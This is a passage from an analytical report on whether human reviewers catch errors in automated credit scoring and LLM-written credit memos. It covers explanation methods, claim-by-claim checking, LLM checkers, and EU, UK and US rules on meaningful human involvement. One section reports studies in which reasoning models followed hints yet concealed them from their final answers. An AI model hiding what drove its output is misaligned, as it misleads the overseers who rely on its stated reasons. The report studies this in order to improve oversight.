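The mathematics is sound, and the problem is worse in practice because common sense can be mistaken. The applicant in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation had a credit history of more than 24 years. In the comparison with random near-passers, the length of that history was the second-largest reason for refusal. The researchers had deliberately made long histories riskier for people who use much of their credit, and the true formula gave almost the same result as the model. An underwriter who didn't know this would probably take the reason for a fault, and could override the model over something it had got right.

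Freiesleben and colleagues discuss a version of Shapley values only in a footnote, but the small model shows that Shapley values can't reveal errors in the data. The lender calculates the 35 points from the model and the recorded data, so it gets 35 whether the missed payment belongs to the applicant or to a stranger. Any method that uses only the model and the recorded data has the same limitation.

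The researchers accept, though, that an explanation can still show people where to look. An applicant who has never missed a payment will know at once that something is wrong if the explanation cites missed payments. A counterfactual that mentions only the debt would give them no such clue. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes counterfactuals as an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. It proposes letting applicants try out a limited number of changes themselves.

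Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they think can justify reversing a decision. The clearest is a correction to the data. If the bank confirms that the applicant never missed the payment, the lender can run the model again, get a score of 90 and approve the loan. The lender can hardly object, since the new score comes from its own model.

The second is evidence that was not in the model's inputs, such as the self-employed plumber's hospital stay and new contract. Extra information can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the lender uses it perfectly, but an underwriter may weigh a hospital stay badly.

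Their third kind, disagreement between equally good models, is weaker than it looks. Suppose the lender trains 100 models of about equal accuracy, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve. Either the 70 or the 30 are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant. But that doesn't mean a refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, because if refusal is correct, all 70 models that refused were right. The split shows that the case is close and deserves a second look. The calculation also assumes that the applicant's data are accurate. If the file mistakenly includes a stranger's missed payment, all 100 models might refuse.

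### Interpretable models and what they cost in accuracy

A lender can avoid many of these difficulties by using a model that people can read directly. The reasons then come from the calculation itself, so there is no separate explanation tool to choose, test or get wrong. An underwriter can redo the sum by hand, and a validator can check whether each penalty makes sense.

A readable model can be more complex than a plain scorecard. The small model in this section has a joint penalty, but anyone can read its four possible scores from a table. Nair and colleagues describe models that add up single factors and pairs of factors, and they recommend constraints that stop a score from moving in the wrong direction when, for example, someone's payment record improves. Readable models still need a reference for ranking the reasons, and they are just as vulnerable to false data as other models.

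The usual objection to interpretable models is that they predict less accurately. A less accurate model refuses more people who would have repaid and lends to more people who won't, and a clear explanation does little to make up for either. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compares two models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. Given a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted and another who repaid, a logistic regression rates the defaulter as riskier 73.4% of the time, and a neural network does so 79.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. For a large lender, that difference could be worth a lot of money, and many applicants would get a different decision.

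The neural network also produced a larger disparity in approvals for a disadvantaged ethnic and socioeconomic group. The usual measure, the group's approval rate divided by everyone else's, was 0.67 for the logistic regression and 0.58 for the network. One method of reducing the disparity raised the network's ratio to 0.84 but lowered its accuracy to 76.5%, which cut its lead over the logistic regression by about half. The logistic regression excluded sensitive characteristics and still scored 0.67, so a readable model can also produce very unequal approval rates.

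These results come from one lender and compare a neural network with a fairly basic alternative. Some of the 5.8-point gap may come from a few combinations of factors that an analyst could add to a readable model. A lender can check this by building the best readable model it can, including a few joint penalties, and testing it against the complex one on recent applications. If the gap nearly closes, the complex model is hard to justify. A large remaining gap is a good reason to keep the complex model, but the lender then also has to pay for explaining it properly.

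Part of that work is giving reviewers a way to recalculate scores. When the applicant's bank confirms that the missed payment was someone else's, an underwriter using the small model can see from the table that the score should have been 90. With a complex model, the underwriter can't tell whether the correction changes the decision unless the lender lets them rerun the model with the correct data.

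## Checking text written by language models

An underwriter who doubts a score can correct the input, run the model again and compare the two scores. A credit memo takes more work to check because it may contain thirty separate claims about the borrower, and its reasons can sound convincing even if they had nothing to do with the recommendation.

### What lenders and wealth managers use language models for

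One of the fuller descriptions comes from TD Bank Group (2026), one of Canada's largest banks, which in May 2026 announced AI agents that prepare applications for mortgages and home equity credit lines. The agents sort the client's documents, extract key figures, calculate income, compare the results with some of the bank's policy requirements and look for discrepancies. *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026) adds that the system gathers missing documents. PYMNTS's *Mortgage Underwriters Get an AI Agent Assist* reports that it then writes a summary memo, which reaches the underwriter before any person has reviewed the file.

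TD reports that preparing a memo used to take 15 hours on average and now takes less than three minutes. The 15 hours probably included a lot of waiting, because Mousavizadeh and Ayles (2026), in *AI backlash hits banking*, put the bank's entire cost of assessing a mortgage application before the agents at $281, or less than $19 an hour for 15 hours of work. TD also describes the agents' results as more accurate, but it gives no error rate for the agents or for the employees who did the job before. Mousavizadeh and Ayles estimate that the bank handles about 420,000 mortgages a year. If agents wrote a memo for each and one in a hundred contained a serious mistake, underwriters would have 4,200 to catch each year. In October, TD Bank Group's *TD expands agentic AI across mortgage operations* (2026) announced two more agent tools for mortgage lending.

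Scotiabank, another Canadian bank, says two new AI agents finish an hour of financial analysis in less than a minute and make credit reviews up to 30% faster (Kervin, 2026, *Scotiabank launches agentic AI tool to give bankers more client time*). Reviews could be faster because the material is better prepared or because people check it less. The deputy chief executive of TBC, a Georgian bank, told S&P Global (2025) that AI produces 60% to 70% of the "credit paper process" for corporate loans, including the company and industry analysis.

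In wealth management, Morgan Stanley (2024) introduced Debrief, which takes notes in client meetings and drafts an email for the adviser to edit and send. *Compliance Insights for Broker-Dealers in the Age of AI* (Saurack, 2026) cites a July 2026 Reuters report that the bank would also test digital assistants that deal directly with wealth clients. An adviser can correct a draft email before the client reads it, but probably could not do the same for an assistant's replies in a live conversation.

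American banks have to design most of their own checks for text written by language models, because US guidance on model risk excludes generative AI. Stanley (2026) writes in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that regulators have signalled that the technology moves too fast for definitive guidance.

### Why a memo is harder to check than a score

Each claim in a memo can contain a different error. Suppose a language model gets each claim right 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent. A memo with 10 claims then has an 82% chance of being free of errors, and a memo with 30 claims has a 55% chance. Confirming the first 20 claims in the longer memo gives an underwriter no information about the other 10.

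The same file can also produce a different memo on a second run, because language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random. Even the decision can change. Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026), in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, asked language models to decide real US mortgage applications and explain the decisions. They gave GPT-5 the same files with two prompts, one asking for a note to a loan officer and the other for a friendly letter to the applicant. GPT-5's decisions matched the lender's 63.9% of the time with the first prompt and 67.9% with the second. At least 4 files in 100 therefore got a different decision, because of the change of prompt, chance or both. Approving every application would have matched the lender's decisions about 75% of the time. Newer models may do better.

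The researchers also trained a smaller model, first to match lenders' decisions and then to write plainly and politely to applicants. They conclude that the second round of training changed the style without materially altering the decisions, since accuracy on the applicant letters slipped only from 84.0% to 82.5%. Their other figures suggest a larger change:

| Applicant letters | Before politeness training | After |
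|---|---|---|
| Share of the lenders' approvals that the model also approved | 88.9% | 96.7% |
| Share of the model's approvals that lenders had also approved | 89.8% | 83.0% |
| Share of the lenders' refusals that the model approved (calculated from the other two) | about 30% | about 60% |

The politer model approved about twice as many of the applicants lenders had turned down. In the researchers' design, the earlier version of the model writes the loan officer's note and the later version writes the applicant's letter. By the same calculation, the note and the letter would give different decisions in at least 13 of every 100 files. A lender can avoid this by making the decision first and generating both texts from it. It should also keep the exact memo the underwriter checked, because a regenerated memo needs a new check.

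### Whether the stated reasons drove the answer

If a separate scoring model produced the recommendation, the language model can only guess at the reasons from the file unless the lender supplies them, for example as Shapley values. Even if the language model made the recommendation itself, experiments suggest that it often doesn't report the actual reasons.

In the usual experiment, researchers ask a model the same test question twice, once with a hint added, such as a professor's opinion or an answer the model isn't supposed to have seen. If the model switches to the answer in the hint, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's text mentions the hint. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic found that reasoning models mentioned some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time.

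Reasoning models write out a long working text before the answer that users see. For *Lie to Me* (2026), researchers searched both texts for words connected with the hint. Three models had especially wide gaps:

| Model | Working text mentioned the hint | Answer mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |

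These rates are approximate because they come from keyword searches, but a few missed synonyms could not explain a gap of more than 90 points. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* found almost no cases of the reverse, where a model mentioned the hint only in its answer. It also found that models followed some hints openly, such as another person's opinion, and others covertly, such as improperly obtained information.

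A credit memo corresponds to the answer in these experiments, so an underwriter who reads only the memo may miss an influence that the working text would reveal. Giving underwriters the working text would help, though not reliably. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites other research from 2026 in which models settled on an answer early and then kept producing reasoning that no longer affected it.

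These percentages don't apply directly to loan files, but a bank can run the same experiment on its own system. It could run a few hundred old files several times each, with and without an added broker's note such as "the branch manager is keen on this one", and count how often the recommendation changed and how often the memo mentioned the note.

Cheng and colleagues try to tie the reasons to the decision by making their model write the explanation first. The decision can then depend on the explanation, but the explanation can still be unfounded. In one example, a lender had refused to refinance $205,000 for a borrower with an income of $42,000. The trained model also refused, citing debt-to-income guidelines, although the file listed the debt-to-income ratio as "not applicable". The researchers present this as an improvement because the model's decision matched the lender's, but the match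 doesn't show that the lender refused for that reason. Three experienced loan professionals preferred the trained model's explanations to the untrained model's in 24 of 30 comparisons. They judged which text was better and were not asked to find false claims.

### Checking a memo claim by claim

A reviewer can check a memo in four steps: split it into claims, trace each claim to a source document, recompute the figures, and look for what the memo leaves out. Here is an invented memo on a small business loan:

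> The company has run a bakery since 2017 and wants £80,000 over five years for two ovens. Sales rose 12% to £560,000 in the year to March 2026. Cash profit was £66,000, which is 1.65 times the yearly debt payments of £40,000, including the new loan. Policy requires 1.25 times. The company has missed no payments in three years. Its customers include a hotel and four cafés. The recommendation is to approve the loan.

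This short memo contains ten claims.

| Claim | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery since 2017 | Company register | Correct |
| £80,000 over five years for two ovens | Application and supplier's quote | Correct |
| Sales of £560,000 | Latest accounts | Correct |
| Sales up 12% | Previous accounts: £500,000 | Correct: 560 ÷ 500 = 1.12 |
| Cash profit of £66,000 | Latest accounts: £46,000 | **False** |
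| Debt payments of £40,000 | Old loan £21,000, new loan £19,000 | Correct |
| Payments covered 1.65 times | Recomputed from the sources | **False**: 46 ÷ 40 = 1.15 |
| Policy minimum of 1.25 | Lending policy | Correct |
| No missed payments in three years | Credit bureau report | Correct |
| Customers include a hotel and four cafés | Sales ledger | Correct |

The model misread one figure, and with the correct figure, the loan falls below the policy minimum. A reviewer who only redid the memo's arithmetic would have missed the error, because 66 divided by 40 is 1.65. To catch it, the reviewer has to recalculate using figures from the source documents.

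Those sources should be the original documents. If the software misread a scan of the accounts and stored £66,000 in a data table, the memo will match the table even though the figure is wrong. Wealth managers have the same problem with AI-written meeting notes, because an adviser who checks a recommendation against them may be comparing one generated text with another.

A mismatch isn't always a mistake, either. In Cheng and colleagues' refinancing example, the loan comes to 80.4% of the home's $255,000 value, but the record lists 79.9%. The public version of the data rounds loan amounts and property values, which could explain the difference. A reviewer needs to find the cause before correcting anything.

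To find omissions, the reviewer has to go through every document in the file, note anything that affects repayment, and check whether the memo covers it. The bakery's file contains an email from the hotel ending its contract. According to the sales ledger, the hotel bought £140,000 of bread last year, a quarter of all sales. If every £1 of lost sales costs the bakery 20p of profit, it loses £28,000 and has £18,000 left to meet payments of £40,000. Even with the memo's inflated profit, it would have only £38,000, so the recommendation would have been wrong even if all ten claims had been correct.

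If the hotel had given notice by telephone, the reviewer would not find it in any document. To find facts like that, the reviewer needs a standard list of questions about the largest customers, the lease and unpaid tax, and sometimes has to call the borrower.

The reviewer can then rerun the model several times with the correct profit and the email, in case its output varies randomly. If it keeps recommending approval, its stated reason about debt payments probably didn't drive the recommendation.

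Checking this memo takes perhaps a quarter of an hour, at a minute or two per claim, plus the time to read the file. An underwriter with four minutes can't do it. A bank could require underwriters to trace the claims that decide the case in every memo (here the profit, the debt payments and the policy minimum), search every file for omissions, and trace all the claims in a random sample of memos. If a tool saves hours per application, the bank has time for these checks.

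### Keeping the score, the policy and the text apart

Tracing is easier if the software doesn't blend everything into one narrative. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a research prototype that gives the reviewer four separate things: a default probability with the Shapley values behind it, passages from the lending policy, figures from a database, and a written summary. The language model doesn't calculate the probability, and a wrongly chosen policy passage can't change it. For the bakery loan, such a system could quote the policy passage that sets the 1.25 minimum, so the reviewer wouldn't have to trust a paraphrase.

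Tiwari tested the parts separately. The best search method put the right policy section first for 26 of 28 questions, the database tool handled all six test queries, and the system sent 43 of 45 requests to the right component. Tiwari tested the assembled package on one applicant, and only to confirm that all the pieces were present and valid. No human reviewers took part, so there is no evidence yet that the layout helps anyone catch an error.

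Reviewers would have many errors to catch. On loans from 2018, the scoring model predicted that 22,091 borrowers would default, but 16,342 of them (74%) repaid. CredWise would present each of those wrong predictions with a list of reasons. The interest rate was among the most influential factors, but lenders usually set the rate based on how risky they think the borrower is. A reviewer who sees "high interest rate" listed as a reason may therefore learn little more than that a lender had already judged the borrower risky.

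The separation also doesn't help with information that fits none of the categories. The hotel's email is not a model input, a policy passage or a database figure, so a reviewer who looked only at CredWise's output wouldn't see it.

### Using a second model as the checker

A bank could give the memo and the file to a second language model and ask it to find mistakes. This model could check every claim in every memo against its source, which no underwriter has time to do, and search a long file for documents that the memo ignores. If it had the bakery's original accounts, it would have a good chance of catching the false profit. Ordinary software can do the sums more reliably than either model.

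A second model helps least with errors that both models miss for the same reason. Suppose 100 memos each contain a serious error and the first checker catches 80. A second checker that is equally good and misses errors independently would catch 16 of the remaining 20, leaving 4. But suppose 15 of those 20 errors come from badly scanned documents, and both checkers work from the same faulty extracts. The second checker would then miss those 15 and catch 4 of the other 5, leaving 16 errors that both checkers missed.

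A checking model from a different company isn't necessarily independent of the model that wrote the text. Cheng and colleagues took a model developed by Alibaba and trained it on explanations written by OpenAI's GPT-5. When GPT-5's decision differed from the lender's, they asked GPT-5 to diagnose its mistake and write a new answer. If GPT-5 later checked the trained model's memos, it might well accept weak reasons like those it had written for the training data.

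A checker can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. Tiwari cites an earlier study of language models as judges, which found that high consistency did not necessarily mean agreement with human ratings. A bank therefore has to test the checker on memos with known errors.

Giving the checker the original documents and having it extract the key figures before it sees the memo can make shared errors less likely. Underwriters can then concentrate on the cases where the two models disagree. They also need to check a random sample of the memos that the checker passed, since an error that both models make produces no disagreement.

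## When the law treats a human review as real

If an underwriter looks at a credit memo for four minutes and signs it, the lender's records will show a human review. The legal effect of that review depends on which law applies. Under EU and UK data protection law, a real review exempts the decision from the rules on solely automated decisions, so lenders have a reason to claim that a person decided. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of credit scoring but gives lenders no exemption in return. American bank supervisors' guidance on models deals with the experts who test a model and hardly mentions the underwriter who uses it.

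### Who decides when the lender follows the score

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, is the main authority on lenders' claims that a person made the decision. A lender had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

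If the Court of Justice had accepted this, OQ couldn't have obtained an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA wouldn't have owed her one because it didn't decide, and the lender couldn't have given her one because lenders generally don't know how a bureau calculates its scores. The Court prevented this by holding that the score is itself a solely automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR then forbids the bureau to produce the score unless one of three exceptions applies. The bureau usually has no contract with the applicant, so it normally needs either explicit consent or a national law with suitable safeguards.

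The ruling rests on a finding that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court of Justice took this finding from the German court that referred the case. The Court of Justice did not examine the bank's procedures or any particular employee's work. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment to mean that human involvement made no difference because the people involved nearly always followed the score.

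So the bureau still has its duties when an underwriter signs the decision, if the score has in practice already settled it. Suppose two lenders buy the same bureau scores. Underwriters at the first refuse 98 of every 100 applicants below a certain score, while those at the second refuse 60, because tax returns and new contracts often change the result. The score plays a "determining role" at the first lender and arguably not at the second. The Court named no percentage, so a lender whose underwriters refuse 85 can't be sure whether the score plays that role in its decisions.

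The law is less clear when the lender calculates the score itself, as the plumber's lender does. The Court was partly worried about a gap in protection when one company calculates the score and another uses it. With only one company involved, the lender could argue that the only decision is the underwriter's. But the Court's definition of a decision depends on the effect on the applicant, and a score that determines nearly every refusal has the same effect whoever calculates it. If underwriters almost never depart from the score, the applicant probably has the better argument.

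The judgment still doesn't provide a way to test whether a review was careful. Underwriters who check every file thoroughly will agree with an accurate score most of the time. If they overrode the score at random, they would look more independent but make worse decisions.

### The ICO's draft test

The ICO describes the UK rules in force since February 2026 as "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*). The applicant has that right only if nobody was meaningfully involved in the decision, so the right depends on how "meaningful" is defined.

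The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), sets out five criteria. The person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where this can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
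- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The list is not exhaustive, and it applies to every decision. A lender that spot-checks one automatic refusal in twenty has therefore made the other nineteen without meaningful human involvement. The review must also come before the lender applies the decision to the applicant. Having people design the model or type in the data isn't enough. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and an employee looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO treats the original decision as solely automated.

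Lenders should also record how the person was involved. The two hypothetical lenders in the first section logged only a name, a time and a decision, which would hardly show this.

The underwriter with 120 files a day fails the test. She can't take the relevant data into account without the bank statements, and she needs a manager's permission to change the outcome. The underwriter with 20 files a day passes if she has the right training. She would still pass if she read the plumber's tax return and didn't notice that the software had recorded a profit of £31,000 as £13,000, because the criteria cover her working conditions and what she looks at, but not whether she finds errors.

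The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May and planned to issue final guidance afterwards. Firms should check for the final text before relying on these criteria.

### What the ICO's auditors ask for

The ICO comes closer to asking for results on the *Human review* page of its audit toolkit. It expects a firm to write down how it will test an AI system, including the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance, but leaves the firm to choose the numbers. The firm should check that the error rate stays within that tolerance and report the results to senior management. It should also log every override with the reasons for it, and give reviewers training, independence and a manageable caseload.

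These accuracy targets apply to the AI system. The reviewers are the instrument that measures it, and the toolkit doesn't require the firm to check the instrument. Suppose a lender decides that no more than 5% of its model's outputs may be wrong. Its employees recheck a sample of 400, of which 24, or 6%, really are wrong. If they notice only half of those and raise no false alarms, they report

12 ÷ 400 = 3%

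and senior management learns that the system is comfortably within its target. The reported error rate depends on the reviewers' *detection rate*, meaning the share of wrong outputs that they identify as wrong, as well as on the model. With a detection rate of 90%, the same sample would have produced a figure of about 5.4% and a failed test.

In its toolkit, the ICO suggests one way to test the reviewers themselves, "mystery shopping", in which a firm supplies deliberately misleading information to make sure that the reviewer's input is meaningful. This resembles a *seeded error*, a known error that a firm places in a reviewer's caseload to see whether they catch it. But the ICO lists mystery shopping among the "options to consider", separately from the measures it expects. It also expects a process for re-reviewing or overturning decisions, for example if there is one "rogue" reviewer, but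 the firm would first have to identify that reviewer.

### Employers who thought people were deciding

The best-documented case of firms misjudging their own reviews comes from recruitment. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most thought their software only supported decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports evidence that they were using it to make solely automated ones.

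Under the employers' processes, software scored each candidate's answers, and a hiring manager saw the scores on a dashboard and chose by hand who went through to the next stage. But when there were many applications, managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of candidates near the bottom. The employers couldn't consistently show how they guarded against managers relying too heavily on the scores.

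In the ICO's case study, software marks job candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but reads the green candidates' answers and some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classifies the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked to reject them. Candidates for the same job can therefore fall under different legal rules, and those with the lowest scores get the least human attention.

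Something similar could easily happen at the plumber's lender, which refers everyone who scores between 560 and 599 to an underwriter. An underwriter who is short of time might carefully read only the files above 580 and confirm the refusals below that score. The plumber, at 572, would then have received a solely automated decision, although the lender's procedures require a human one. In the UK, a lender that mislabels a decision this way offers the applicant neither the rights that come with an openly automated refusal nor a real review.

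Thirty employers are a small group, and hiring differs from lending in many ways. The ICO describes how managers worked but does not count the good candidates they turned away. Still, the finding shows why a firm's own description of its process is poor evidence. The ICO's draft impact assessment also mentions evidence of "inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement".

### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

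The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. A lender that builds its own scoring model is both. The two articles will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people overseeing it to:

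- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

For the plumber's underwriter, this might mean a screen that shows which factors lowered the score, warns that the model was trained on few self-employed applicants, and lets her rerun the model with a corrected income.

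Article 14 also names automation bias. The provider must enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the output, particularly when the system makes recommendations for people to act on. A warning on the underwriter's screen might satisfy this requirement. The article doesn't require evidence that she resists the bias once she knows about it.

Article 26 requires the deployer, here the lender, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. An underwriter who can't override the system without her manager's permission may lack the authority. One who has four minutes for a review and no bank statements could argue that she lacks support, but the Act doesn't define the word and sets no limit on caseloads. Lenders must also monitor how the system works and follow the provider's instructions. Banks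 can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial services law, so banking supervisors' expectations will probably matter more to them than the wording of Article 26.

The Act allows one person to review a credit score, but it is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it.

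### Why a reviewer doesn't make a system low-risk

Lenders can't avoid these duties by arguing that their model only advises an underwriter. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems on the high-risk list, such as those that perform a narrow preparatory task and don't materially influence the decision. But the exemption never covers systems that profile individuals, and predicting from someone's data whether they will repay is profiling. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement also doesn't affect how a system is classified.

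Lenders therefore face opposite incentives under the two EU laws. Evidence that underwriters really decide may reduce a lender's duties under the GDPR, but under the AI Act the lender must also show that those underwriters are fit for the job. A sensible lender would keep one set of evidence for both purposes. If it told the data protection authority that underwriters often depart from the score, but told its AI Act supervisor that the score is so reliable they rarely need to, one of the two regulators would eventually question the inconsistency.

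### Effective challenge in the United States

American bank supervisors address human review through their guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve and the other two federal banking agencies jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) on 17 April 2026. It replaced SR 11-7, which had set expectations for banks' models since 2011. The new guidance describes *effective challenge* as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risks and bring about appropriate changes.

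These experts need the expertise to find a flaw in the model, the independence to report it, and the standing to get it fixed. A validator who proves that a scoring model misjudges the self-employed lacks that standing if the head of lending can ignore the finding.

The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism just for not following it. The agencies can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It doesn't address online lenders outside banking organisations.

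SR 26-2 also leaves out much of what an underwriter now sees. Suppose a large American bank refuses the plumber after an underwriter has considered a machine-learning score, a memo from a language model, and a rule that caps debt repayments at 40% of income. SR 26-2 covers the score. It doesn't cover the memo, because generative and agentic AI are outside its scope, but the agencies still expect the bank's general risk management to guide its controls for such tools. It doesn't cover the 40% cap either, because a fixed rule without statistical theory behind it doesn't count as a model.

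### Challenging a model and reviewing a case

Effective challenge and case review find different errors. Suppose the bank's model scores every self-employed applicant 20 points too low. No single file looks wrong, so an underwriter could review hundreds without noticing. A validator with 50,000 past loans can compare the model's predictions for self-employed borrowers with what they repaid. SR 26-2 calls this *outcomes analysis*.

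Suppose the model is excellent, but one file in a thousand wrongly includes another person's default. That is 50 of the validator's 50,000 files, too few to noticeably change any measure of accuracy. An underwriter with the right documents could find the mistake in a few minutes, but only if the file reaches her.

A bank can therefore pass a rigorous validation while its underwriters catch none of the model's errors, and good underwriters can't make up for a model that misjudges a whole group. Validation and underwriter review can still help each other. If underwriters reverse a third of the refusals for the self-employed but only a twentieth of the rest, validators have a reason to look at how the model treats the self-employed. SR 26-2 encourages this kind of feedback from the people who use a model. It doesn't address how well they judge individual cases, and its advice to compare outputs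 with outcomes applies to models, including those whose design relies heavily on expert judgement.

### The FSB's practices and other countries' rules

According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the FSB's final report contains 12 voluntary practices that firms can adapt to their size and risks. One is to maintain effective human supervision in proportion to the risks, complexity and autonomy of each use of AI.

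The Financial Stability Board's June consultation draft gives more detail on what "effective" involves. Firms assess "whether human overseers are providing effective oversight", and use performance measures that reward the quality of reviewers' decisions. They track overrides and analyse the patterns. Where AI agents make recommendations, firms look into reviewers who always approve them unchanged, who may be rubber-stamping, and reviewers who override them so often that the agent may be at fault. To keep monitoring objective, firms assign it to staff who didn't design or develop the system.

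The draft states more clearly than any of the other texts that a firm should evaluate its reviewers as well as its models, but it doesn't specify how. A firm could settle for tracking override rates, even though a rate of zero may mean either that the reviewer is careless or that the outputs were all correct.

National rules elsewhere mostly guarantee that a review is available. Under the Monetary Authority of Singapore's 2018 principles on AI, firms should let customers appeal AI-driven decisions and should consider relevant, verified information that customers add. The plumber could then submit the new contract. The authority proposed broader guidelines on AI risk in November 2025.

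In Canada, the federal financial supervisor's Guideline E-23 takes effect on 1 May 2027. It counts AI and machine-learning methods as models and, unlike its American counterpart, does not exclude generative AI. The guideline is mainly about managing models, but Quebec's private-sector privacy law addresses individual decisions. It gives people subject to an exclusively automated decision the chance to put their case to an employee who is in a position to review the decision.

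The United Arab Emirates has several overlapping regulators. In the Dubai International Financial Centre, a financial zone with its own laws, people can object to a solely automated decision with serious consequences and require a manual review. The law there doesn't specify how thorough that review must be.

### Which texts require proof that reviewers catch errors

| Text | What the firm has to show about human review | Does it have to show that reviewers catch errors? |
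|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after SCHUFA | That the score doesn't in practice determine the decision | No |
| ICO's draft guidance | That a capable person with authority considered each decision | No |
| ICO's audit toolkit | Test plans, override logs, training and workable caseloads | No, though it suggests mystery shopping |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A system that people can oversee effectively, and overseers with competence, training, authority and support | Not expressly |
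| SR 26-2 | Expert, independent and influential challenge to models, as non-binding good practice | No |
| FSB's June draft | That the firm assesses whether oversight is effective, as a voluntary practice | In effect yes, but by a method the firm chooses |

None of these texts sets a minimum detection rate or requires a firm to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. The AI Act would give a supervisor the best legal argument for demanding such evidence. Article 9 requires providers to test that high-risk systems comply with the requirements in the same section of the Act, which include Article 14 on human oversight. If a provider has to test whether people can oversee its system effectively, the natural test is to give them outputs with known errors and count how many they find. A provider whose testers caught only one error in ten would struggle to show that its system complies.

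The provider could reply that Article 14 only obliges it to *enable* effective oversight, and that working instructions and an override button do so. That reading would make the word "effectively" nearly redundant, so the supervisor's reading seems better, though no court has ruled on the question. Even if the supervisor is right, the provider's test would measure only its participants under test conditions, so it would give little assurance about a lender whose own underwriters get four minutes a file.

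## Setting up the review: what experiments show

A lender decides what underwriters see, in what order, and how long they have for each file. Researchers have varied these choices in controlled experiments, where they know which AI outputs are wrong and can count how many of the errors participants catch. The results are a reasonable guide to which arrangements help. But most participants were students or members of the public, so the results are a poor guide to how many errors a particular lender's underwriters would find.

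### Adding a person to a good model

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments, mostly on AI that didn't generate text. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than people alone when people were better at the task than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

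In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find 420 newer papers and extract their results. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The researchers audited only 30 papers at each stage, so the data probably contain some mistakes. Still, the pattern is the same as in 2024, even though the studies are almost entirely different.

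Adding an underwriter to an accurate model can therefore make the average decision worse. The best reason to add one is that she can use information the model lacks, such as the plumber's new contract.

Part of the problem is automation bias, which affects professionals too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Their accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong. Experienced radiologists were less affected, but not immune. The paper also cites a 2022 experiment in which recruiters who had a better AI read résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than those who had a deliberately imperfect one. If underwriters behave similarly, improving a lender's model may make them worse at catching its remaining errors.

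### The FCA's trial of four explanations

The largest experiment on credit decisions covered here comes from the FCA. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, recruited 8,860 UK adults online and showed each five credit card applications. Participants saw the applicant's profile, the decision and an explanation of how an algorithm had helped to make it. They imagined they were the applicant and either accepted or challenged the decision. They knew the algorithm could make mistakes and earned money for correct answers.

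The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four kinds of explanation:

- The *data-centric* explanation listed all the information available to the algorithm, where it came from and the average for past applicants. It didn't reveal which items the algorithm had used.
- The *features-based* explanation listed only the items the algorithm had used, how important each was, and whether it helped or hurt.
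- The *combined* explanation listed the same items as the features-based one and added their sources and averages.
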